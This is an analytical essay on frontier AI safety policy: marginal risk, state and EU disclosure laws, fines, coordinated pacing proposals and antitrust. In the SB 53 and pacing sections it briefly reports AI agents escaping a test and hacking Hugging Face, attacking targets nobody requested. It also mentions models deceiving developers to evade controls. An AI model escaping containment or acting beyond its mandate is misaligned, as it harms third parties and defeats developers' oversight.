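Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. A company can correctly judge that its model's marginal risk is small and still contribute to a steady rise in total risk.

Suppose three companies take turns releasing models, and each new model can do everything the earlier ones could and a little more. Each company has a rule against releasing a model that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by a full percentage point, a figure invented for this example.

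| Release | Risk before | Risk the model adds | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's first model | 0% | 0.9 points | 0.9% |
| Company B's first model | 0.9% | 0.9 points | 1.8% |
| Company C's first model | 1.8% | 0.9 points | 2.7% |
| Company A's second model | 2.7% | 0.9 points | 3.6% |
| Company B's second model | 3.6% | 0.9 points | 4.5% |
| Company C's second model | 4.5% | 0.9 points | 5.4% |

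Every company follows its rule and can truthfully say that its latest model adds less than one point of risk, but the total is now six times what it was after the first release.

If Company A withdrew both its models, the risk would not fall, because the newest models from B and C can do everything A's can. Company A can therefore say that its marginal risk is zero. But if all three companies withdrew their models, the risk would fall from 5.4 percent to zero.

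The companies could instead measure each model's risk as though no other AI existed, as Anthropic promised to do in 2023, and agree not to release any model with a total risk above 2 percent. Company C's first model would have a total risk of 2.7 percent, so C would have to improve its safeguards or withhold the model. The same limit would apply to every later model, so the total would stay at or below 2 percent.

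A fixed limit has a drawback when only one company follows it. If its competitors have already released equally dangerous models, the company protects almost nobody by withholding its own, and its customers lose a useful product. This is the best argument for considering marginal risk, and it is strongest for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can simply choose another model. It is much weaker for accidents, because the risk that a rival's AI system will escape control does not make a company's own system any safer.

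Google DeepMind's framework lists rivals' models as one factor in judging the risk of misuse, but not in judging whether models that can automate AI research are safe enough to deploy. The company does still compare its protection of those models' weights with the security of similar models.

Anthropic tries to account for the risk from the whole industry. If it decides that this risk is high but justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, its Risk Report must say so. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the small contribution plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

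In the example, these rules would make Company C disclose that the total had reached 5.4 percent, but would not stop it from releasing the model. To prevent such a release, a company would also need a limit on the total, or at least on how much its own small additions could add up to over several releases.

### Can a company see enough of its rivals?

All these clauses depend on what a company knows about its competitors. Anthropic admits in Appendix A that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgment.

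Weak safeguards are usually easier to detect than strong ones. A company can buy access to a rival's released model and try to get dangerous answers from it, and one reliable jailbreak may show that the safeguards are weak. If the rival has released the model's weights, anyone can test it thoroughly. But a hundred failed jailbreaks don't prove that the safeguards are strong, since the next one might work. Outsiders also can't see how well a rival protects its weights or monitors its own staff's use of AI. A company will therefore find it easier to justify relaxing its safeguards than to show that it must strengthen them.

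Even evidence that a rival is careless can be misleading. A tester who gets a dangerous answer from the rival's model may not know that the rival would have noticed and banned the account the next day. OpenAI's promise to confirm the situation rigorously is therefore important, but its framework does not specify what evidence would be enough.

Unreleased models are even harder to assess, but Anthropic needs to know what its competitors will soon develop to know that it is in the lead. Suppose it has three serious competitors and is 95 percent sure, for each one, that the competitor is not close behind. If the three cases are independent, Anthropic can be only 86 percent sure that none of them is close. The policy requires "clear evidence" but does not specify whether 86 percent would be enough.

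Competitors can also influence what Anthropic believes. A rival that has nearly caught up might hide its progress so that Anthropic thinks it has a safe lead and slows down. A rival that wants Anthropic to adopt expensive safeguards might exaggerate its own safeguards. Anthropic hopes companies will invest in demonstrations of safety that others can understand, but it may reasonably ignore any it can't check.

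A company's default safeguards matter because the evidence about its rivals will often be unclear. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards, which the company could lower if its rivals were lax. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic must strengthen only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two policies might often lead to similar decisions. But when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, the old policy would have kept the strong safeguards in place, while the new one doesn't require them.

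Anthropic would prefer that third parties oversee all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. A third party could examine each company's unreleased models and internal records without sharing them with the others. It could then tell Anthropic whether every competitor had met the standard, so Anthropic would no longer make that judgment itself when it might benefit from finding that one had not.

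## Do disclosure laws remove the disadvantage of going first?

A third party could oversee every developer only if a law or an agreement gave it that power. The first laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and the European Union, are more modest. They require large developers to write a safety framework and show it to the public or a regulator.

When every developer has to publish a framework, none falls behind by publishing one. But keeping a strict limit that rivals have not adopted is a greater disadvantage, and requiring developers to publish does not make them adopt strict limits.

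Suppose the shopkeepers who would all like to close on Sundays must now post their opening hours and keep to them. A shop that posts "closed on Sundays" must stay closed, and a neighbor that posts "open Sundays when there is demand" can still take the first shop's customers without breaking the rule.

A disclosure law that makes a developer's safety commitments enforceable in court could help in an assurance game, where a rival would prefer to hold back too and only doubts that the first developer will honor its commitment. Enforcement gives the rival more reason to trust that commitment. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival gains by racing even if it trusts the commitment, so a law would have to impose the same limit on both developers, with a penalty larger than the gain from racing.

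### Three sets of rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights, and dangers from models it uses only internally.

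A large developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes its risk assessments and outsiders' role in them. A system card can serve as this report. About every three months, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) copies most of this. One difference is that the New York Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the ten topics. Another, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to carry out the law and consider further publication requirements, while California's agency has no similar power. Illinois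 has passed a third law of this kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most capable general-purpose models. A company can show that it complies by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter give their safety framework to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only a summary of it, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

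| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; only those with over $500 million in revenue need a framework | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public sees | The framework and a report on each new model | The same | Summaries, where necessary |
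| What the regulator receives | Summaries of internal-use risks; incident reports, usually within 15 days | Summaries of internal-use risks; incident reports within 72 hours; details of ownership | The framework, a report on each model, and reports of serious incidents |
| Who sets the content | The law lists topics; the company chooses its thresholds and safeguards | The same, but the regulator can add requirements | The Code requires measurable risk levels; the company chooses them |
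| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signed; takes effect on January 1, 2027 | In use since August 2025; the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |

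The Code goes furthest toward setting the content. In the passage METR reproduces, signatories must define risk tiers that "are measurable," including at least one that the model has not reached. A company whose new model passes its highest tier must therefore add a higher one. California requires companies only to describe how they define their thresholds. The Code also lets signatories go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This resembles a pause commitment shared by all signatories, although each company still decides what is acceptable.

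The Code protects companies' secrets better than California's law because the AI Office sees more than the public does. But competitors can't read each other's full frameworks, so a company that wants to know whether its rivals have adopted strict limits has to trust the AI Office to insist on them.

New York nearly set a common limit of its own. As Cooley explains, the version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." It also required a yearly independent audit. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the legislature removed both provisions in March 2026. Although "unreasonable" was vague, a developer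 that held back a dangerous model under the original law would have known that its competitors were legally bound to do the same.

### Fines for breaking one's own promises

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework." Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. The threat of a fine makes a developer's promises more credible, but the developer writes the framework itself.

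It is easier to prove that a company broke a precise promise than a vague one. In 2025, xAI set a limit of answering less than 5 percent of dangerous questions. If a company bound by that limit released a model that answered 6 percent, the attorney general would need little more than the test result to show a violation. If the company had only promised to keep the rate "low," its lawyers could argue that 6 percent met that standard.

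A developer can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the change and the reasons for it. A developer whose new model exceeds a limit in testing could raise the limit, release the model, and explain the change a few weeks later. It would face criticism but would not have violated the framework in force at the time of release.

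Several parts of SB 53 have the opposite effect. A framework that omits any of the ten required topics does not comply. The law bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, so they cannot safely claim to have done more than they did. It also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, which helps expose breaches that outsiders would never see. New York removed similar protections from the RAISE Act.

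Precision can protect a company too. A company that promises a rate below 5 percent and measures 3 can show that it complied, while one that promises "appropriate" safeguards may have to persuade a court that they were appropriate after something has gone wrong. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what constitutes a violation remains legally unclear, so companies can't yet tell which kind of wording carries less legal risk. The least risky framework for a company may be one with precise limits it is certain to meet, which would be easy to enforce but would not make anyone more careful.

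Regulators could reduce the advantage of vague wording by insisting on more detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the first choices California faces. If the state accepts a paragraph of generalities on each topic, other companies will have little reason to write more.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is small for companies of this size. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in that much in about 18 hours, and one with $20 billion does so in about 26 minutes. According to an official analysis for the California Assembly, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million late in the process. The European maximum of 3 percent of yearly revenue equals about 11 days' revenue for any company large enough that 3 percent exceeds the €15 million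 floor.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains 11 percent of the prize by racing when its rival holds back. If the prize were worth $10 billion, a fine would have to exceed $1.1 billion to make racing unprofitable. California could in principle raise the total by counting many violations, and a lawsuit would also take up a company's time and damage its goodwill. Still, the fine alone is unlikely to hold a developer to a limit that has become very expensive to keep. It is better suited to cheaper promises, such as running a test on schedule, where even a $1 million fine would exceed the cost of the work.

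This somewhat weakens the worry about vagueness, because companies with little to fear from the fine have little reason to rewrite their frameworks to avoid it. But lawyers often choose the wording, and they may want to avoid any violation, however small the penalty.

### What happened to the frameworks

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by separating its legal duties from its voluntary policy. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers good practice, which may exceed or differ from what the law requires.

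The compliance document covers more risks than the policy Anthropic had at the time. METR's list of the risks in that policy includes weapons, cyber operations and automated AI research, but not loss of control as a separate category. The compliance document probably adds loss of control because SB 53 names a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as one source of catastrophic risk. It is easier for a legislature to broaden frameworks by listing the subjects they must cover than to get companies to make firmer promises about each subject.

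Having two documents also lets a company choose which promises it can be fined for breaking. It can put the steps it is sure of in the compliance document and more ambitious goals in the voluntary one, where missing them does not breach the legal framework. This could encourage companies to publish difficult goals. But California may be unable to enforce a strict promise that appears only in a voluntary policy. The ban on misleading statements still covers what a company says outside the compliance document about managing catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

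Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, citing competition. Fear of a fine does not explain this well, because the company had already moved its legal commitments elsewhere. A new definition of automated research also made the voluntary policy more specific about what would count as dangerous, but the policy became less firm about what Anthropic would do in response.

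xAI replaced its framework on December 31, 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect, and gave the new one almost the same name the law uses. The timing suggests that the law prompted the revision. But xAI had already softened several promises before the governor signed the bill, so the law cannot be the whole explanation for vague wording there. xAI's lawyers might have anticipated the bill, or xAI might simply have wanted more freedom.

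These two companies' revisions do not show that enforcement made frameworks vaguer in general. Researchers could score the 2026 versions against the same 65 criteria SaferAI used for the 2025 versions, to see whether companies had added firm promises or only more text. They would learn most from comparing companies above and below California's revenue limit, because those below it do not face the fine. Even that comparison would be rough, since the EU's rules took effect only five months before California's.

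### Who remains outside

The leading American developers have revenues well above $500 million, so the companies that compete most directly at the frontier have similar duties in California. But revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up could raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it had any revenue. It would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about any model it released, but it would not need a safety framework.

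Computing power is also an imperfect measure, because better methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. The original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning smaller models trained to imitate it, but the amended law does not. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens relatively harmless models, while a narrow one misses some dangerous ones. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

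Foreign developers are not automatically exempt. New York's law applies to models operating there, wherever the developer is based. California's law doesn't explicitly limit where it applies, although the law firm Cooley notes that California courts generally presume state laws don't apply outside the state. In practice, California would struggle to collect a fine from a company that has no office there and releases its model weights for anyone to download.

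In Europe, a company can decline to sign the Code, but the AI Act still applies to it. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that declines must still assess and reduce systemic risks, and must find another way to show that it has done so. It might try to do less than the Code demands, but it also gives up a ready-made way to satisfy the regulator, so declining is not clearly an advantage.

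Some events fall outside the rules even when the company is covered. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California, this did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53. Most of the law's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm. As a result, a developer may not have to report a near miss to anyone, even if it would be a useful warning to every developer.

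After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the state's framework to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). We would expect this from a company that has to pay for new safeguards and wants its rivals to pay for them too, but a company might also do it to repair its reputation after an embarrassing incident.

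### Proposals that would set a minimum

Three federal proposals would go further than the state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in early December, when none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would leave to a company's own framework.

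- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Independent organizations would check developers. The original version, from July 2026, also required model cards, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, with duties that varied by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
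- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. A developer with a vague framework would still have to satisfy someone else that its model was safe enough.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would make models meet safety standards set by the government, and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

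The SAFE AI Act would do the most to remove the disadvantage of going first, because a developer could not gain by choosing a weaker standard than its rivals. The FRONTIER Act would improve the evidence about whether companies do what they say. That would make promises more believable, but auditing a promise does not make it stricter. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has proposed annual audits that would at first examine only whether a company had followed its own stated process. A company with an undemanding process would pass such an audit easily.

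California may move first. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards and mandatory third-party oversight for developers on November 18, 2026. Outside audits may arrive even sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

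### Cost and competitiveness

Critics object that companies will have to follow a different law in every state. Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and argues for a single federal law that overrides the states. So far, the laws are more alike than this suggests. New York adopted California's definitions and framework topics, so a company can use much of the same framework in both states. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois let developers meet some duties by complying with equivalent federal standards. In California and New York, however, this covers incident reports but not frameworks.

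The revenue limit also keeps the relative cost down. A hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year would be at most 1 percent of revenue for any company required to publish a framework. Most of these companies were writing frameworks and system cards before the laws required them. The burden would grow if states began to set conflicting safety standards, which is the best argument for a federal law. But if a federal law replaced state requirements with weaker ones, companies would save money partly because they had to do less. None of the three proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws.

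The other objection is that American companies will lose ground to foreign ones. Pielemeier and colleagues summarize a statement in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. This is an argument against requiring approval before release. It has little force against SB 53, which requires no approval and lets a developer publish its report on the day it releases the model.

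The objection applies more directly to a law strong enough to make every American developer wait. Such a law would remove the disadvantage among the companies it bound, but they could still lose ground to developers it did not reach. How much they lost would depend on how far behind those developers were and whether they could sell in the same markets. New York and the EU can at least apply the same rules to foreign companies that want to sell there.

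AEI is cautious for a different reason. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A legislature that had set a test score as its danger threshold in 2023 would probably have chosen a test that is useless today. The EU Code partly avoids this problem by requiring companies to set their own measurable limits. A company can still set a generous limit, but a regulator or competitor who sees the number can at least tell that it is generous.

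## Can competing developers agree to hold back together?

Developers could agree on a common limit without waiting for a law if each were willing to hold back as long as the others did. In 2026, some of their leaders began to call for such a limit.

### What an agreement needs

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer gains 11 by racing while the other holds back. To remove that temptation, an agreement needs:

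1. a shared standard, precise enough that two companies testing the same model would agree on whether it had to wait
2. nearly simultaneous adoption, because a company that stops a month before its rivals gives them a month
3. a way to check compliance, even for models that nobody outside the company has seen
4. a cost for breaking the agreement that outweighs the gain
5. coverage of every developer that could take the lead while the others wait

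Better checking allows for a smaller penalty. If the others catch a cheat half the time, the penalty in this game has to be above 22, which would be $2.2 billion for a prize worth $10 billion. The threat of a return to racing can be enough without a fine, as with the earlier promise to hold back only if the rival does.

### The employee letter and Amodei's two essays

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing that automation.

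The employees wanted the means to make and check an agreement, which they said did not yet exist, but they proposed no limit themselves. The letter may also have built some trust. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. In an assurance game, a developer that would like to hold back may race because it doesn't realize that its rivals feel the same way. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so their companies' rivals could see that some senior people there took the idea seriously.

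Anthropic's chief executive made a more specific proposal in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training altogether. He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

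- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. They are the best way so far to check training runs and unreleased models. Amodei postponed setting the standard itself and the consequences of breaking it.

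*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, responded favorably to the call. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. But a company gives up very little by praising a proposal.

By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This law could meet all five requirements within the United States, but Congress has not passed it.

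Amodei's preference for slowing down over stopping depends on his belief that developers can build AI safely if they take enough care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Amodei is wrong, even a well-enforced 90-day wait might be far too short.

### The White House Joint Commitment

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarizes its four points. The companies would adopt controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They would give their oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems. Third parties would evaluate the companies, and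 an independent committee of each board would review reports on the controls.

The commitment originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to deadlines in December with the White House's SI (Super Intelligence) Force. The table compares the revised commitment with the Seoul commitments.

| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
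|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | One text, but each company sets its own thresholds | Four common points, but each company sets its own minimum standards |
| Timing | Publish a framework by February 2025 | Safety team, outside auditor and roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Checking | No named body; companies explain what part outsiders play, if any | An outside auditor and a board committee |
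| Penalty | None | None |
| Signatories | Sixteen companies, later twenty, including three from China | Six American companies |
| Promise to stop | Yes, if a company cannot keep the risk below its threshold | Not among the four points |

The outside auditor is the main improvement on Seoul. But each company hires its own auditor, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Their findings will also do little to reassure competitors who can't see them.

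President Trump called the agreement "morally binding," but Duball reports that no one announced any way to enforce it. As with Seoul, outsiders can at least check the simplest promises. By January 1, it should be clear which companies have named an auditor.

The larger difference is that the new text has no equivalent of Seoul's promise to stop. An auditor could confirm that all six companies had kept the Joint Commitment even while they were racing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more positive and considers it a step toward a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the commitment was only a start.

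Amodei observes that the White House was recommending steps similar to his embedded evaluators less than three weeks after Anthropic had adopted them alone. This could be an example of others following a first mover. But the Hugging Face hack had already put pressure on the whole industry, and a company can hire an auditor without giving anyone employee-level access.

Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in Seoul, were not among the six. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Microsoft did join Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia in signing the Dumfries House Principles in December. A British foundation drafted these ten principles for responsible development after King Charles III invited the industry to a meeting in Scotland. They include a commitment to "a human-centred approach," which does not specify when a developer should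 hold back a model.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body. It could supply the shared standard that both agreements lack by defining when a model needs stronger safeguards and how to test whether it does. But the three companies can't make other developers adopt the standard. A developer that ignored it would lose business only if customers or regulators required it, as the European Union did with lead-free solder.

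### What antitrust law allows

The Seoul text let each company choose its own thresholds. This made the agreement weak, but it also let the companies avoid a legal problem, because an agreement among competitors to hold back looks more like a cartel the more firmly it binds them.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks a joint pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could readily see it as an agreement to restrict output, a classic cartel offense.

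His analysis suggests roughly this ranking of what competitors might do together:

| Joint activity | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Share signs of a cyberattack and ways to defend against it | Low, because a 2015 cybersecurity law exempts it |
| Test each other's released models | Probably low; OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 |
| Exchange safety research or reports of incidents | Probably low if they exchange nothing about prices or product plans |
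| Write open technical standards for safety tests | Probably low unless the standards shut out competitors |
| Test each other's unreleased models | Less certain |
| Agree to delay or stop developing models | High |

A good motive may not protect developers from antitrust liability if they agree to a delay. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe work, and the Court rejected the argument. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition.

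A company that pauses alone does not violate Section 1, because it has agreed with nobody, but it is not always clear whether a company is acting alone. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that gets close to building AGI first. Felstead argues that if OpenAI only promised to stop competing, it might be acting alone, but the other project would presumably have to accept its help, which could make the arrangement an agreement. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's public promise to match its rivals' safeguards under certain conditions looks unilateral. If several companies announced matching delays one after another, a court might wonder whether they had privately agreed to do so.

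Successful plaintiffs in such a case can normally collect three times their losses. If a court found that an unlawful slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $5 a month each for a year, their losses would be $600 million and the companies would owe $1.8 billion. That is far above California's maximum fine, so companies may face much larger penalties for agreeing to hold back than for breaking a promise to hold back.

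A lawsuit in September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of coordinating to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). These are the four companies whose leaders had supported Amodei's proposal that month. The plaintiffs will have to show more than public support for an idea, because that is not an agreement. Even a weak lawsuit might make company lawyers reluctant to let executives discuss the subject.

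Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have tried to reduce this risk. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators at one point secured a "narrow antitrust exemption" for AI companies in the annual defense bill. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a proposed bill with the limited aim of keeping antitrust law from deterring legitimate collaboration on AI security risks. An exemption for security work would most clearly help companies that want to exchange warnings or test each other's unreleased models. It would not help them slow down together unless it also covered agreements to restrict output.

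The companies later went further and approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Felstead proposes amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific danger, as long as the process is public, temporary and open to review. The Act ensures that courts judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit plaintiffs to their actual losses, but it currently excludes agreements that restrict output. Under the amendment, a pause triggered by a newly discovered capability might qualify, but an open-ended slowdown would not.

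Most of the experts consulted by the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed any formal exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. Companies can already ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal and later became chair of the Federal Trade Commission, is now a vice chair of the SI Force. New guidelines may therefore be easier to get than a new law, though they would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

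### Would the leaders write rules against smaller rivals?

Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objects that the biggest companies would write the rules to suit themselves and hold back everyone else. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, similarly called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported. Regulatory capture happens when companies turn the rules that should restrain them to their own advantage. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse."

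There are good reasons to be suspicious of calls for a coordinated slowdown. Karpf points out that Anthropic is in the lead and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down equally, the leader would stay ahead. Amodei himself says one benefit of coordinated pacing is that developers could do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." A joint slowdown might also let the companies spend less on training while charging customers the same prices.

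The effect on smaller companies depends on which models a rule covers. Suppose the leader is five months ahead of a smaller developer and has to wait 75 days before using each new model in its research. If only the most capable models are subject to the wait, the smaller company can gain up to two and a half months on the leader each time, but if everyone has to wait, the gap stays at five months. A rule tied to capability would not cover a smaller developer such as Cohere until it had built a model as dangerous as the leaders' models, when there would be no safety reason to exempt it.

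Amodei's proposed wait fits this pattern fairly well, since it would apply when a developer has a much stronger model, and his own company would be among the first to have one. That is some evidence against the charge that he is only trying to block competitors. It doesn't address the cost of audits, which is harder for a small company to bear, or who sets the threshold. If a body founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sets it, Cohere has a legitimate complaint even if all three have good intentions. Giving smaller developers and independent experts a vote would help, as would leaving the final decision to a public agency.

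### The problem of Chinese developers

An agreement among American companies would leave out Chinese developers. Three of them signed in Seoul, but none signed the Joint Commitment. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The size of the American lead limits how long American companies could hold back. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and keep up their current pace. If the American companies stopped, they would lose their lead in six months. If they worked at half speed, the lead would last a year, but they would make six months' progress in that time. Either way, they could delay their most dangerous models by six months at most before a Chinese developer drew level.

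Amodei hopes pacing could provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels. If the United States has a six-month lead, gaining that much time would require China to slow down too. This is probably why he wants the United States to hold safety talks with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. These controls could extend the lead but might also make the Chinese government less willing to cooperate. So far, the two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

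The six-month limit may be too pessimistic because, as Askell and colleagues noted, followers learn a great deal from leaders. If Chinese developers partly depend on copying methods and models that American companies release, they would slow down somewhat when the Americans did. Even a short delay has some value, and the American companies could agree to one without China if they were willing to give up part of their lead.

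### Holding back without an agreement

Two of the leading developers have already slowed down on their own. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

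In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. The effect may be so small because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the delay and its competitors do not slow down. If another company would have reached a dangerous capability first, Anthropic's delay does not postpone it at all.

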